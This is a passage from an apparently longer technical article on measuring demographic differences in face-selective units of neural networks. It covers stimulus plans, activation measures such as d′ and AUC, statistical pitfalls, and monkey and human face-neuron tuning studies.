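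### Age has an order and ethnicity does not

Because age is ordered, activation can be plotted against apparent age to find where it peaks. The horizontal axis should show the age that raters see, because equal steps in the latent vector may not produce equal steps in years. Liang and colleagues note that attributes can change at different rates in different parts of the latent space. Growing up also changes a face's proportions more and its skin less than growing old does, so a single straight direction probably can't capture both well.

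The seven race groups in FairFace have no natural order. Kärkkäinen and Joo object to ordering them by skin colour because skin colour has one dimension and race has many. In their data, a standard measure of skin colour did not separate East Asian faces from White ones, and the measure also depends heavily on lighting. One series of images can change gradually from White to East Asian and another from White to Black, but a face halfway along one has no particular place on the other. For this reason, Liang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their three groups. An ethnicity test therefore gives a mean activation for each group, plus a curve for any pair of groups that seems worth the extra work.

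Most datasets label apparent sex with two categories, but raters can place faces on a scale from clearly female to clearly male. They used a five-point scale for the transects.

All of these variables describe how a face looks to other people. A person's date of birth, ancestry or gender identity can affect a unit only by affecting the pixels it receives. A generated face depicts no real person, so its perceived attributes are the only ones to measure. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare this to Michelangelo's *David*, which people see as male although it is a block of marble. Their raters largely agreed, with a typical spread of about a tenth of the scale.

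Agreement is lower for some groups. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked 19 people to sort faces by race. They identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89 to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The raters' own backgrounds also matter, because people are better at telling apart faces from their own group. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not ensure their raters came from different parts of the world.

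### When the tools share the skew

The test is meant to reveal the effect of skewed training data, but image generators also learn from skewed data. StyleGAN2 tends to produce Caucasian-looking faces by default. Wei and colleagues generated 56,000 faces with eight text-to-image models, and in six of these models more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old. Prompts for negative emotions such as sadness or fear shifted the results towards white, middle-aged men, so changing the expression with these models can also change the sex, age and ethnicity of the face.

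A generator trained on unbalanced data can make a drop in activation look larger or smaller than it would be for real faces. If its training data included very few old Black women, it may draw them badly, with smeared skin or lopsided eyes, and activation then falls because the picture is poor. *SynthFaces* (2026), a synthetic dataset designed for demographic balance, warns that combinations that were rare in its generator's training data may have lower fidelity or less variety. The generator may also make these women look more like the faces that were common in its training data, for instance by making them look younger. The unit then receives something closer to a typical face, and activation falls less than it would for a real woman of 75.

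Attribute classifiers cause a subtler problem. If a classifier tends to label short-haired women as men, and a researcher uses its labels to find the direction for "male", moving along that direction will also shorten the hair. A unit that is sensitive to hair will then seem sensitive to sex. Checking the finished pictures with the same classifier won't expose the mistake, because it also treats short hair as a sign of being male. This is why Balakrishnan and colleagues paid people to rate the faces before they fitted any directions. Liang and colleagues took their race and gender labels from a public classifier, which is cheaper, and relied on human ratings afterwards. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to label some of their pictures, and its labels matched the intended race and gender in 97.9% of them. That is good evidence that the intended group is recognisable,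 but it doesn't show what else changed.

### A stimulus plan

A test of one unit could use all 48 combinations of two apparent sexes, six ages (about 5, 15, 25, 45, 65 and 75) and four ethnic groups (White, Black, East Asian and Indian). The ages extend well below and above the likely age of the typical face because the predictions of the typicality and attribute-shift hypotheses can differ at the ends of the range. The plan includes only one of the three groups that Wei and colleagues' raters confused.

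Each cell should contain at least 20 identities. The simplest way is to generate 20 starting faces and make all 48 versions of each, for 960 pictures. Every comparison between groups then uses versions of the same starting faces. If one version fails inspection, all versions of that starting face should be discarded. Otherwise, groups that the generator draws badly would have fewer and perhaps unusually good pictures. Because this also discards usable pictures, several hundred starting faces may be needed. Liang and colleagues kept only 300 of 1,000 starting faces after inspection, with six versions of each.

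People who don't know the intended values should then rate every picture for apparent sex, age, ethnicity, expression, hair length, facial hair, make-up and realism. Nine raters per question would give 69,120 ratings, which would cost about 830 dollars at the 1.2 cents per rating that Balakrishnan and colleagues paid. The raters should come from several regions, and the analysis should use their average rating instead of the intended value. The ratings also show whether the pictures differ in unintended ways, for example whether the women in them smile more than the men.

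All faces should be frontal, the same size and neutral in expression. In *EEGFaceSem* (2026), a dataset of brain recordings made while people looked at generated faces, a grey oval frame hid everything around the face. The frame would work here too, but the pictures without faces also need it, because an oval outline may itself excite a face-selective unit. Any such effect should then raise the non-face baseline as well.

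Brightness and contrast are harder to handle. Replacing each pixel value *x* inside the oval with *m* + *s*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that picture's pixels, gives all pictures the same average brightness *m* and contrast *s*. This keeps the order of light and dark regions within the face, a kind of pattern that some face cells in monkeys respond to. But skin colours differ partly in brightness, so the adjustment also removes some of the difference between the groups. The test should therefore use both the original and the adjusted pictures. It should also include White faces darkened to the average brightness of the Black faces, with nothing else changed. If the darkened faces lower the activation as much as the Black faces do, brightness is enough to explain the fall.

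For a few of the starting faces, versions that differ only in smile or only in lighting are useful for comparison. A drop in activation of 2 between ages 45 and 75 means little if a smile also lowers it by 2.

Finally, the test needs a set of real photographs, ideally 20 per cell from FairFace. The cells for people over 70 will be the hardest to fill, because the 842 images in that age group average about 60 for each of the 14 combinations of race and gender, before excluding those with sunglasses or turned heads. Photographs reintroduce hair and background as confounds, but they don't share the generator's weaknesses. If activation falls for old women in the generated pictures but not in the photographs, a fault in the generator is the first explanation to check.

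## Measuring how far activation falls

A group's mean activation is informative only when compared with the non-face baseline, which is the unit's mean activation for images without faces. Even this comparison doesn't show how many of the group's faces the unit fails to distinguish from other things, because that also depends on how widely the activations vary.

### Four measures

In the formulas below, *g* is the mean activation for the group in question, *r* is the mean for the reference group and *b* is the non-face baseline. The standard deviations of the activations are *s* for the group's faces and *s*₀ for the non-faces.

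| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Retained response | (*g* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*) | How much of the extra activation that faces of the reference group produce is left for this group? |
| Miss rate | Share of the group's faces with activation below a fixed threshold *t* | How many of these faces would a detector built from this unit overlook? |
| D-prime (d′) | (*g* − *b*) / √((*s*² + *s*₀²) / 2) | How far does the group lie from the non-faces, compared with the usual scatter? |
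| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Probability that a random face from the group has a higher activation than a random non-face, counting ties as half | How well does the unit rank this group's faces above non-faces, whatever the threshold? |

A retained response of 1 means that the group's faces raise the activation as much as the reference group's faces do, and 0 means that they raise it no more than lamps do. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of faces above the threshold against the share of non-faces above it, for every possible threshold. An AUC of 0.5 means that the activation separates faces from non-faces no better than chance, and 1 means that every face activates the neuron more than every non-face.

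Neuroscientists often use d′ to decide whether a brain cell is face-selective, as in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*. They usually compute one d′ for all faces together, but this test requires a separate d′ for each group.

The AUC closely resembles a measure from research on software that scores online comments for toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) measures how often toxic comments that refer to one identity group score higher than harmless comments from the rest of the data. A low value indicates that the software will tend to overlook toxic comments about that group. If we replace toxic comments with faces and harmless comments with non-faces, we get the AUC in the table.

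### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. For non-faces and for each group of faces, a unit's activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean for non-faces is 1, and an image counts as a face if its activation exceeds 3. The last row is for a second unit, which differs from the first only in its response to elderly women of another ethnicity.

| Group | Mean | Retained response | Miss rate | d′ | AUC |
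|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 10 | 1.00 | Almost 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Women of the same age and ethnicity | 9 | 0.89 | Almost 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Children | 6 | 0.56 | 0.1% | 5 | 1.00 |
| Elderly women of another ethnicity | 4 | 0.33 | 16% | 3 | 0.98 |
| The same elderly women, second unit | 1.2 | 0.02 | 96% | 0.2 | 0.56 |

For the elderly women, the first unit's retained response is (4 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.33. The threshold is one standard deviation below their mean, and about 16% of a normal distribution falls below that point. The unit therefore still detects about 84% of these faces, despite losing two thirds of its extra response to them. About 2% of the non-faces also exceed the threshold.

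The second unit retains 0.02 of the response and misses 96% of the faces. If we knew only that both units respond "much less" to elderly women of another ethnicity, we would class them together, even though the first is a usable detector of these women's faces and the second is nearly useless.

No single column is sufficient. The first unit's AUC is almost perfect for every group, so AUC alone wouldn't show that the response is nearly half lower for children's faces. Borkan and colleagues note that a small shift in one group's scores leaves the AUC unchanged as long as no positives and negatives swap places, so they also compare one group's positives directly with everyone else's. In the example, a random face from the reference group has a higher activation than a random woman's face 76% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

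The retained response has the opposite weakness, since it does not account for scatter. If the standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, the retained response for elderly women would still be 0.33, but the first unit would miss 37% of their faces and d′ would be only 1.

### Why the raw ratio misleads

It may seem simpler to divide one mean by the other. For the elderly women and the reference group this gives 4 / 10 = 0.40. Now add 10 to every activation of the first unit. The means become 14 and 20, and the ratio rises to 0.70, although the unit distinguishes the same images exactly as well as before. The baseline has also risen, from 1 to 11, so the retained response is (14 − 11) / (20 − 11) = 0.33, as it was. The miss rate stays the same too if the threshold moves up to 13. (InsideBias, a method for finding bias in trained networks, uses a ratio of activations between groups.)

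*Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, discusses this problem in general. A ratio is a fair summary only if the zero point is justified. Many units have no justified zero point, because training can add any constant to their output.

Common selectivity indices have the same problem. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) takes the difference between a unit's mean activation for its favourite class and its mean for all other classes, and divides it by their sum. In the example, this gives (10 − 1) / (10 + 1) = 0.82 for the reference group and the non-faces, but adding 10 to both activations lowers it to 0.29. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* applies a similar index to faces and objects but first subtracts the unit's response to a blank image, which removes the effect of an added constant. It counts a unit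 as face-selective if the index exceeds 1/3, meaning that the unit responds at least about twice as strongly to faces as to objects. The index needs a special rule when objects push the activation below the response to the blank image. For example, values of 3 for faces and −1 for objects would give 2, although the index should not exceed 1. The retained response needs no such rule, because a negative value means that the group's faces activate the unit less than non-faces do.

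The retained response still depends on which non-faces are used. If the comparison set contains animal heads as well as lamps and trees, the baseline might be 3 instead of 1, and the elderly women's retained response would fall from 0.33 to 0.14. A published value therefore means little without a description of the non-faces, and comparisons between units should use the same set.

### Where to put the threshold

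With a threshold of 3, the first unit misses 16% of the elderly women's faces. If a researcher had instead tuned the threshold on equal numbers of non-faces and faces from the reference group, the most accurate threshold would be halfway between the two means, at 5.5. At that threshold, the unit misses almost none of the middle-aged women, 31% of the children and 93% of the elderly women. Changing only the threshold makes the unit look like a detector for a subclass of faces.

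Le and colleagues tuned their thresholds in much this way, on test images with few children or elderly people. A better rule is to set the threshold so that a fixed share of a separate set of non-faces, say 2%, exceeds it. No group's faces then influence the threshold. Reporting the miss rates at two or three other thresholds is also useful, because nobody knows which threshold, if any, the rest of the network uses.

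Without miss rates, a unit can appear to detect an object even if it misses most examples of it. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures of selectivity on the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most, 59 showed a monarch butterfly, and the unit scored 0.92 on the index that divides a difference of means by their sum. But a threshold just below those 60 images missed 95% of the 1,241 butterflies in the test. With the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, over 99% of the images above it showed something else.

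That last figure sounds worse than it is, because only 0.17% of the images showed butterflies. Even a rather good detector will raise mostly false alarms if its target is that rare. The miss rate and the AUC don't depend on how common faces are in the test set, which is a good reason to prefer them here.

Gale and colleagues conclude that hit rates and false-alarm rates measure selectivity better than indices based on means. Means are still useful for comparing groups, as the children in the example show, but they should not be reported alone. The researchers analysed only images that AlexNet had classified correctly. Doing the same in a test of groups would be harmful, because if a network fails to recognise many children, the analysis would leave out the images that matter.

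### Which number to take from the network

A convolutional channel applies one filter at many positions in the image, so it produces a map of numbers. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) turns the map into a single activation by averaging over all positions. One could also take the maximum.

Suppose an activation map has 196 positions, with a value of 12 at the 8 positions on the face and 0 everywhere else. The mean is 0.49 and the maximum is 12. If long hair covers 4 of the face positions and their values drop to 0, the mean halves but the maximum stays at 12. A difference between women and men that appears only in the mean may therefore reflect how much of the face is visible. Computing both measures takes little computation and gives some protection against this confound.

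Many networks also replace every negative value with 0 before passing it on. In the butterfly unit, 596,734 of 721,536 activations were exactly 0, including those for 72 butterfly images. This clipping can hide large differences. For example, a unit's values before clipping might be about −1 for children, −3 for non-faces and −5 for elderly women. After clipping, all three values are 0, and so is the retained response for both children and elderly women, even though children came much closer to activating the unit.

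The values after clipping are the right ones for studying what information about a face the unit passes to later layers, because those layers receive only the clipped values. The values before clipping show how far a group's faces are from activating the unit, and might reveal that a slightly different picture of a child would activate it. When most values are 0, d′ becomes unreliable because the standard deviation no longer describes the scatter well, but the AUC still works.

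The choice of layer also matters. Krug and Stober tested three networks trained on ImageNet by fitting linear classifiers that guess a face's race, age and gender group from the activations in one layer. The classifiers separated the 126 groups best in the middle layers and could not separate them in the input or output layers. They succeeded mostly on the images used for fitting and had low accuracy on new images, which weakens the evidence. Still, the result suggests that a face-selective unit from the middle of a network could show a strong effect of age while one near the output shows little. A researcher who tries every layer and reports only the unit whose activation differs most between groups will probably exaggerate the problem. It is better to choose the layers in advance and report all face-selective units in them. Raw activations often have different scales in different layers,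 but the retained response and d′ can be compared across layers because multiplying every activation by 5 changes neither.

### Combinations of attributes

The lowest mean for the first unit belongs to a group that differs from the reference group in sex, age and ethnicity at once. The effects of these attributes may simply add up, or they may interact. Among women, the interaction between age and ethnicity is

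(elderly, other ethnicity) − (elderly, same ethnicity) − (middle-aged, other ethnicity) + (middle-aged, same ethnicity),

where each bracket stands for that group's mean activation. In the example the first mean is 4 and the last is 9. Suppose that elderly women of the reference group's ethnicity average 7 and that middle-aged women of the other ethnicity average 6. The interaction is 4 − 7 − 6 + 9 = 0. Age lowers the activation by 2 and ethnicity by 3, and together they lower it by 5.

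But both of those groups could also average 8.5. Each attribute alone would then lower the activation by only 0.5, and the interaction would be −4. A researcher who varied age and ethnicity separately would find two small drops and miss the women whose faces produce only a third of the response. The stimulus plan includes all 48 combinations mainly for this reason.

Some evidence suggests that such interactions occur. When Krug and Stober averaged the activations of each group, the differences between genders appeared mostly between the ages of 10 and 59. They suggest that hairstyles, make-up and facial hair differ most at those ages. In one layer of the VGG16 network, the patterns for men in their thirties looked very similar across races, while those for men in their sixties were easier to tell apart. These visual comparisons of whole layers don't show how large the interactions are in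 a single unit.

Clipping can also create an interaction where there was none. If the value starts at 10 and two attributes each lower it by 6, either alone gives 4 and both together give −2, which clipping raises to 0. The formula then gives 0 − 4 − 4 + 10 = 2. Before drawing conclusions from an interaction near zero activation, it makes sense to check whether it also appears in the unclipped values.

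### A significant difference can be tiny

With enough images, almost any difference in mean activation between groups becomes statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would rarely arise by chance if the true means were equal. Statistical significance is therefore a poor measure of how large the difference is.

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied a network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people to tell people apart. They recorded the 512 units of its top layer for 22,248 face images and tested whether each unit's mean activation differed between images labelled female and male. It differed significantly in 71.5% of the units, even though they divided the usual 5% significance level by 512 to allow for the number of tests.

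Yet gender explained on average only 0.45% of the variance in a unit's activation, and 4.1% in the most affected unit, while the person's identity explained 69.1% on average. The earlier result alone could suggest that many units respond more strongly to men or to women, and these percentages alone could suggest that gender plays no role.

Both results are possible because the sample is large. With 22,248 images, a unit passes the test if gender explains about 0.07% of its variance, a gap of about 0.05 standard deviations between the two means. The average effect of 0.45% corresponds to a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations. In the worked example, mean activation for women's faces is one standard deviation below that of the reference group, and sex would explain 20% of the variance in a sample with equal numbers of faces from each group.

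Small effects in single units can still add up. A classifier that combined all 512 units identified the labelled gender correctly for 91.1% of the images. For the question of what one unit encodes, though, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations is hardly a reason to doubt that it responds to faces of both sexes. (Parde and colleagues had a different question and did not compare faces with non-faces, so we can't calculate a retained response from their results.)

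The number of tests also matters for the stimulus plan. Comparing 47 groups with the reference group at the 5% level would produce two or three significant differences on average, even if the unit responded identically to every group.

### Count people, not pictures

Counting ten photographs of one elderly woman as ten independent pieces of evidence about elderly women is a mistake called pseudoreplication. If the unit happens to respond weakly to her, it will probably do so in most of the ten. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

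The usual measure of the problem is the intracluster correlation. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the variance between clusters, which here are people, divided by the total variance. A correlation of 0 means that activations for two images of the same person are no more alike than activations for images of different people, and 1 means that all images of a person produce the same activation.

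Parde and colleagues treated each image as a separate observation, although they had about six images per person. A rough calculation from the variance that identity explains puts the intracluster correlation at about 0.6. If so, their 22,248 images provide about as much evidence on gender as 5,000 images of different people would. Fewer than 71.5% of the units would probably pass a test that accounted for this correlation, but the average effect would still be 0.45%.

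The stimulus plan has the same structure, since comparing all female with all male versions involves 480 pictures of each sex but only 20 starting faces. Changing the sex may also affect the activation more for some starting faces than for others. In simulations by Aarts and colleagues, ignoring this kind of variation raised the false positive rate from the intended 5% to as much as 20 to 50%.

A simple remedy is to compute the difference between the female and male means for each starting face and then test the 20 differences. Aarts and colleagues prefer multilevel models, which analyse all the pictures at once and estimate the variation between clusters, because they think averaging wastes information. But *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* (McNabb and Murayama, 2021) shows that the two methods give the same result when all clusters are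 the same size, and attributes the supposed loss of power in earlier simulations to a test that is too lenient in small samples. Since the stimulus plan gives every starting face the same number of versions, averaging seems good enough.

Twenty people per group are enough to estimate a mean fairly well but not a miss rate. In the worked example, the retained response of 0.33 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.38. If the unit missed 3 of 20 elderly women, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 5% to 36%. Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points on either side would take around 200 women.

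Miss rates near zero need care. If the unit misses none of 20 faces, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if we knew for certain that it never misses. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied this problem for systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They recommend a different formula, the Wilson interval, with an adjustment if the same people appear repeatedly. For 0 misses in 20, it gives a range from 0 to 16%. The true miss rate for elderly women in the example falls within that range, so a test with no misses on 20 faces doesn't rule it out.

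The uncertainty in the retained response is harder to calculate because its denominator is also an estimate. Franz recommends Fieller's method, whose confidence interval contains every ratio *R* for which the numerator minus *R* times the denominator does not differ significantly from zero. If the reference group averages 10 and the non-faces 1, simpler approximations work just as well. But if the reference group averages only 1.3, the true denominator might be zero, and the interval can include every possible value. This is correct, because a unit that barely responds to faces has almost no response to retain. Franz also warns against calculating a ratio for each person and then treating the ratios as ordinary measurements.

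Finally, choosing the reference group and measuring the retained responses on the same images distorts the results. The reference group is usually the one with the highest mean, and the highest of 48 means is likely to be partly luck. If a unit's true mean were 10 for every group, with the scatter of the worked example, the highest observed mean would be about 10.5, and the other groups would appear to retain only 95% of the response. Choosing the reference group on half of the starting faces and calculating the retained responses on the other half avoids this problem. *Network dynamics of human face perception* similarly uses only the even-numbered trials to find face-selective electrodes in recordings from the human brain. The same precaution is needed when picking face-selective units in a network, because the best of several thousand will nearly always look somewhat better than it is.

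## What the shape of the decline shows

A retained response of 0.3 for five-year-olds shows how far activation falls, but not at which ages it falls. Activation may decrease a little with each year younger the faces look, or it may stay high from 75 down to 25 and then drop sharply. A tuning curve, which plots activation against age, distinguishes these cases. Neuroscientists developed such graded tests on single neurons, mostly in monkeys, and their recordings show which curves real face-selective neurons produce.

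### Plateau, slope and drop

The curves in this table are invented. They use the six ages from the stimulus plan, and the non-face baseline is 1 in every row.

| Curve | Age 5 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Steady slope | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Sharp drop to the baseline | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sharp drop to a middle level | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

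We would expect a plateau from a unit that encodes faces of all ages alike. But a unit that responds only to men's faces would also produce a plateau if every face in the series were a man's.

A steady slope fits an attribute shift, but typicality can produce the same curve if the ages tested stop short of the peak. For example, a unit that responds most to 80-year-olds would activate more and more as the faces age from 5 to 75.

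In a sharp drop, most of the change happens within a small part of the range. The ten years from 15 to 25 make up a seventh of the age range in the table. They account for a seventh of the change on the steady slope and all of it in the last two rows. Such a jump suggests that the unit sorts faces into two groups, but it doesn't show that the unit treats one group as non-faces. In the last row, five-year-olds still average 6 and retain 0.56 of the response.

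On the steady slope they retain only 0.30. With the threshold of 3 and the standard deviation of 1 from the earlier example, the unit with the steady slope is worse at detecting children, because it would miss about 16% of five-year-olds, while the unit with the drop to 6 would miss 0.1%.

### Neurons that follow a learned boundary

In a classic demonstration of a sharp change, David Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys in 2001 to sort computer-generated blends of cats and dogs, with the category boundary halfway. These blends can distinguish neurons that follow visual similarity from neurons that follow a category. A picture that is 60% cat looks more like one that is 40% cat than like a pure cat, so a neuron that follows similarity should respond about equally to the two blends. A neuron that follows the category should respond to the 60% blend as it does to a pure cat, and quite differently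 to the 40% blend. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, reflected the category. After the researchers retrained a monkey to sort the same pictures into new categories, the activity reflected the new ones.

A sharp change can therefore come from a rule the animal learned in training, even if the pictures change smoothly. A network trained to label faces "adult" or "child" might well contain units whose activation drops at some age in adolescence. We have less reason to expect such a drop in a network that learned only to separate faces from other things.

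Neurons can distinguish faces from other things without such training. The review *Functional organization and visual representations of human ventral lateral prefrontal cortex* describes a small number of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that respond strongly to faces and weakly or not at all to common objects, scrambled faces and coloured shapes. These responses were equally robust whether or not the monkeys had learned a memory task.

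Some human neurons respond according to what a person believes they are seeing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2014) showed people ambiguous blends of two faces, and used adaptation, the after-effect of looking at another face first, to bias them towards seeing one person or the other. Many neurons in the medial temporal lobe fired according to which person the viewer reported seeing, and their response was mostly about the same as to the unblended photograph of that person. An ordinary image network cannot show this effect, because the same pixels always produce the same activation.

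### Ramps in the macaque face patches

Steady slopes are common among neurons that respond to faces. The main evidence comes from Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone's *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (2009). They used brain scans to find the middle face patch, a small area of the temporal lobe, in three macaques and recorded from 286 of its neurons. By their index, 94% were face-selective.

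They drew cartoon faces because facial features are hard to vary one by one in photographs. This method depends on the neurons responding to cartoons, which they did. In 66 neurons, the average response to cartoon faces was 83% of the response to real ones, while the response to objects was 17%. With the response to objects subtracted from both, the response to cartoons was (83 − 17) / (100 − 17) = 0.80 of the response to real faces.

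The cartoons had 19 adjustable features, such as the distance between the eyes, the size of the irises and the ratio of the face's height to its width. Each feature could take 11 values, from −5 to +5. All 19 features changed randomly and independently every 117 milliseconds while the researchers recorded from the neurons. To get the tuning curve for iris size, they averaged a neuron's firing rate over all the moments when the irises had a given size, whatever the rest of the face looked like.

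Of 272 neurons, 90% were tuned to at least one of the 19 features. Those neurons were tuned to 2.8 features on average and at most eight, so the typical neuron showed no detectable tuning to about 16 features. A near-plateau was therefore by far the most common result.

Of the tuned curves, 62% peaked at one of the two extreme values, compared with the 18% expected if peaks were equally likely at all 11 values. Two thirds of these had their minimum at the opposite extreme, and they were on average almost straight. So about four in ten of all tuned curves ran from the highest response at one end to the lowest at the other. The extremes went beyond any real face, with eyes that nearly merged in the middle or touched the edges of the head.

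A neuron that responds almost only to faces can therefore still fire steadily more or less as a facial feature changes. A third of the recorded neurons responded most to the largest irises. Children's irises are large relative to their faces, so such a neuron would probably fire more for a six-year-old than for her father if nothing else about the faces affected its response. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the neuron encodes only children's faces.

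The slopes also depended on the presence of a face. For 49 neurons, the researchers varied one feature on an otherwise constant face and then varied the same feature alone. Without the rest of the face, 14 neurons lost their tuning. In the other 35, the curve kept roughly the same shape but was on average 2.2 times as steep when the whole face was present. If these neurons had been responding to something like the width of any dark disc, removing the chin and hair should have made little difference.

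Freiwald and colleagues also predicted the response when two features change together, first by multiplying the separate curves for each feature and then by adding them. The predictions correlated with the actual responses at 0.89 and 0.88 respectively, so data like these barely distinguish the two rules. The choice of rule still matters for combinations of attributes. If old age alone halves a unit's extra response to faces, and a change of ethnicity alone also halves it, multiplication leaves a quarter of the extra response and addition leaves none. The two rules differ most for the groups with the lowest activation.

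The same procedure works on artificial units. *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons* repeated the cartoon experiment on a computer model of the middle face patch. The example units were each tuned to between one and nine features. One responded most strongly to narrow-set eyes and large irises, and another was tuned only to the direction of the face.

### Position along an axis

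Le Chang and Doris Tsao proposed in 2017 that many such slopes come from one simple rule. They marked points on a set of faces and calculated how the faces varied along 50 dimensions, 25 for shape, such as the distance between the eyes, and 25 for appearance, such as skin tone and texture. They used these dimensions to generate 2,000 new faces, which they showed to macaques while recording from neurons in three face patches, according to Scientific American's *How We Save Face*.

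*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the rule as a formula:

*r* = **c**·**f** + *c*₀

Here *r* is the neuron's response, **f** is the list of the face's 50 values, **c** is a list of 50 weights and *c*₀ is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of faces, called the neuron's preferred axis, and only a face's position along that axis affects the response. Two faces that differ only at right angles to the axis produce the same firing rate, even if they look very different. Chang and Tsao made such faces and found that single neurons did respond to them alike. Tsao, quoted in Medical News Today's *Facial recognition not as complex as previously thought*, said each face cell "is blind to other features". Chang and Tsao also reconstructed the faces that a monkey saw from the responses of 205 neurons, 106 in one patch and 99 in another.

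On this account, the same neuron can produce both a plateau and a slope. Let **a** be a vector of length 1 in face space that points in the direction of increasing apparent age. A step of size *t* in that direction changes the response by *t* **c**·**a** = *t*|**c**| cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the age direction and the neuron's axis. The response curve is steepest when *θ* is 0 degrees, half as steep at 60 degrees, and flat at 90 degrees.

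If the axes pointed in random directions in a space of 50 equally scaled dimensions, cos *θ* would typically be about 1/√50, or 0.14. Most neurons' slope along age would then be about a seventh as steep as the slope along their own axis. A weak effect of age, sex or ethnicity would therefore be normal even for a neuron whose axis has no particular connection with any of them. Real axes are surely not random in this way, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect before attributing one to the training data.

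A neuron with axis coding may still fail to detect some faces. Its response keeps falling in a straight line towards the low end of the axis, so faces far enough along may produce no more response than an object does. Whether any real faces lie that far out depends on the line's intercept and slope, so the plot needs a non-face baseline even when the decline is perfectly straight.

An older proposal, norm-based coding, predicts a different curve because it holds that a neuron's response depends on how far a face lies from the average face, and in which direction. *A Flexible Neural Representation of Faces in the Human Brain* cites support from monkey recordings and from human brain scans, in which the signal grew as faces differed more from the average. *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity* describes single neurons whose firing rose almost linearly as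 a face changed from the average to a particular person and then to a caricature of that person at 160% strength.

If a face-selective unit worked like this and its average face resembled a 40-year-old white man, its activation could be lowest for such a man and higher for a young girl, the opposite of what typicality predicts. However, Freiwald and colleagues rarely found that activation was lowest near the middle of a feature's range.

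A commentary on Chang and Tsao's *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* argues that monkeys lack humans' expertise in recognising individual faces, so it is unclear why a successful readout from their neurons should explain how people do it. The face-selective neurons that researchers usually record lie mostly in a groove called the superior temporal sulcus. Destroying this area on both sides of the brain has only a small effect on monkeys' recognition of individual faces, but it severely impairs their ability to tell where someone is looking. Experimenters may therefore be reading identity from neurons that contribute little to the monkey's own recognition of faces. This objection doesn't affect the shape of the curves, but it weakens any claim about the function of their slopes.

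### A slope that reverses

In the simplest form of axis coding, each neuron has one fixed axis. Shi, Bi and colleagues tested this in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) by showing macaques 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 pictures of other objects, each for 150 milliseconds. They described each picture with 60 numbers derived from a late layer of AlexNet, then calculated two axes for each neuron, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces. If the neuron used a single axis for everything, the two should agree.

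Over the whole response, a neuron's face axis and object axis did not match. The object axes consistently pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. A neuron's face axis explained none of the variation in its responses to objects, and its object axis explained none of the variation in its responses to faces.

Dividing the response into 20-millisecond windows showed why. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two axes were aligned, and both pointed towards faces. At about 100 milliseconds, the neurons switched to a face-specific code, and the switch took less than 20 milliseconds. In one face patch, the face axis clearly reversed along the two main dimensions in 62% of the neurons. Tuning to finer features appeared at the same time. The axis for objects stayed the same throughout.

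For one example neuron, the new tuning direction ran from a masculine, light-skinned face with a sharp chin to a feminine, dark-skinned face with a round one. So at least part of this neuron's sensitivity to sex and skin tone emerged after the early phase, which Shi and colleagues link to detecting a face. The later phase improved discrimination between individual faces. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports a compatible order in people, where a group of neurons distinguished faces from places before it distinguished one face from another.

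The switch also makes the slopes in older recordings harder to interpret. If a neuron responds more strongly to higher values of a feature for 50 milliseconds, then more weakly to them for the next 50, averaging over both periods may produce a plateau.

A standard image network has no such time course, because each unit outputs one number per picture. As a control, Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on AlexNet units and found that their face and object axes were correlated, as expected if each unit has a single axis. This difference between brains and networks matters for our question because, if a unit's axis points from objects towards faces, any face further along it will activate the unit more. Differences in activation between groups of faces may then be a by-product of face detection, and the groups that activate the unit least are those whose faces lie closest to objects in the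 network's feature space.

### A region of face space

Neurons deeper in the human brain seem to follow a different rule. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues recorded from neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of neurosurgical patients. In the main experiment, 12 patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. The researchers used a face recognition network to arrange the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. They then marked where on the map each neuron fired more than expected by chance, estimating the chance level by shuffling the responses 1,000 times.

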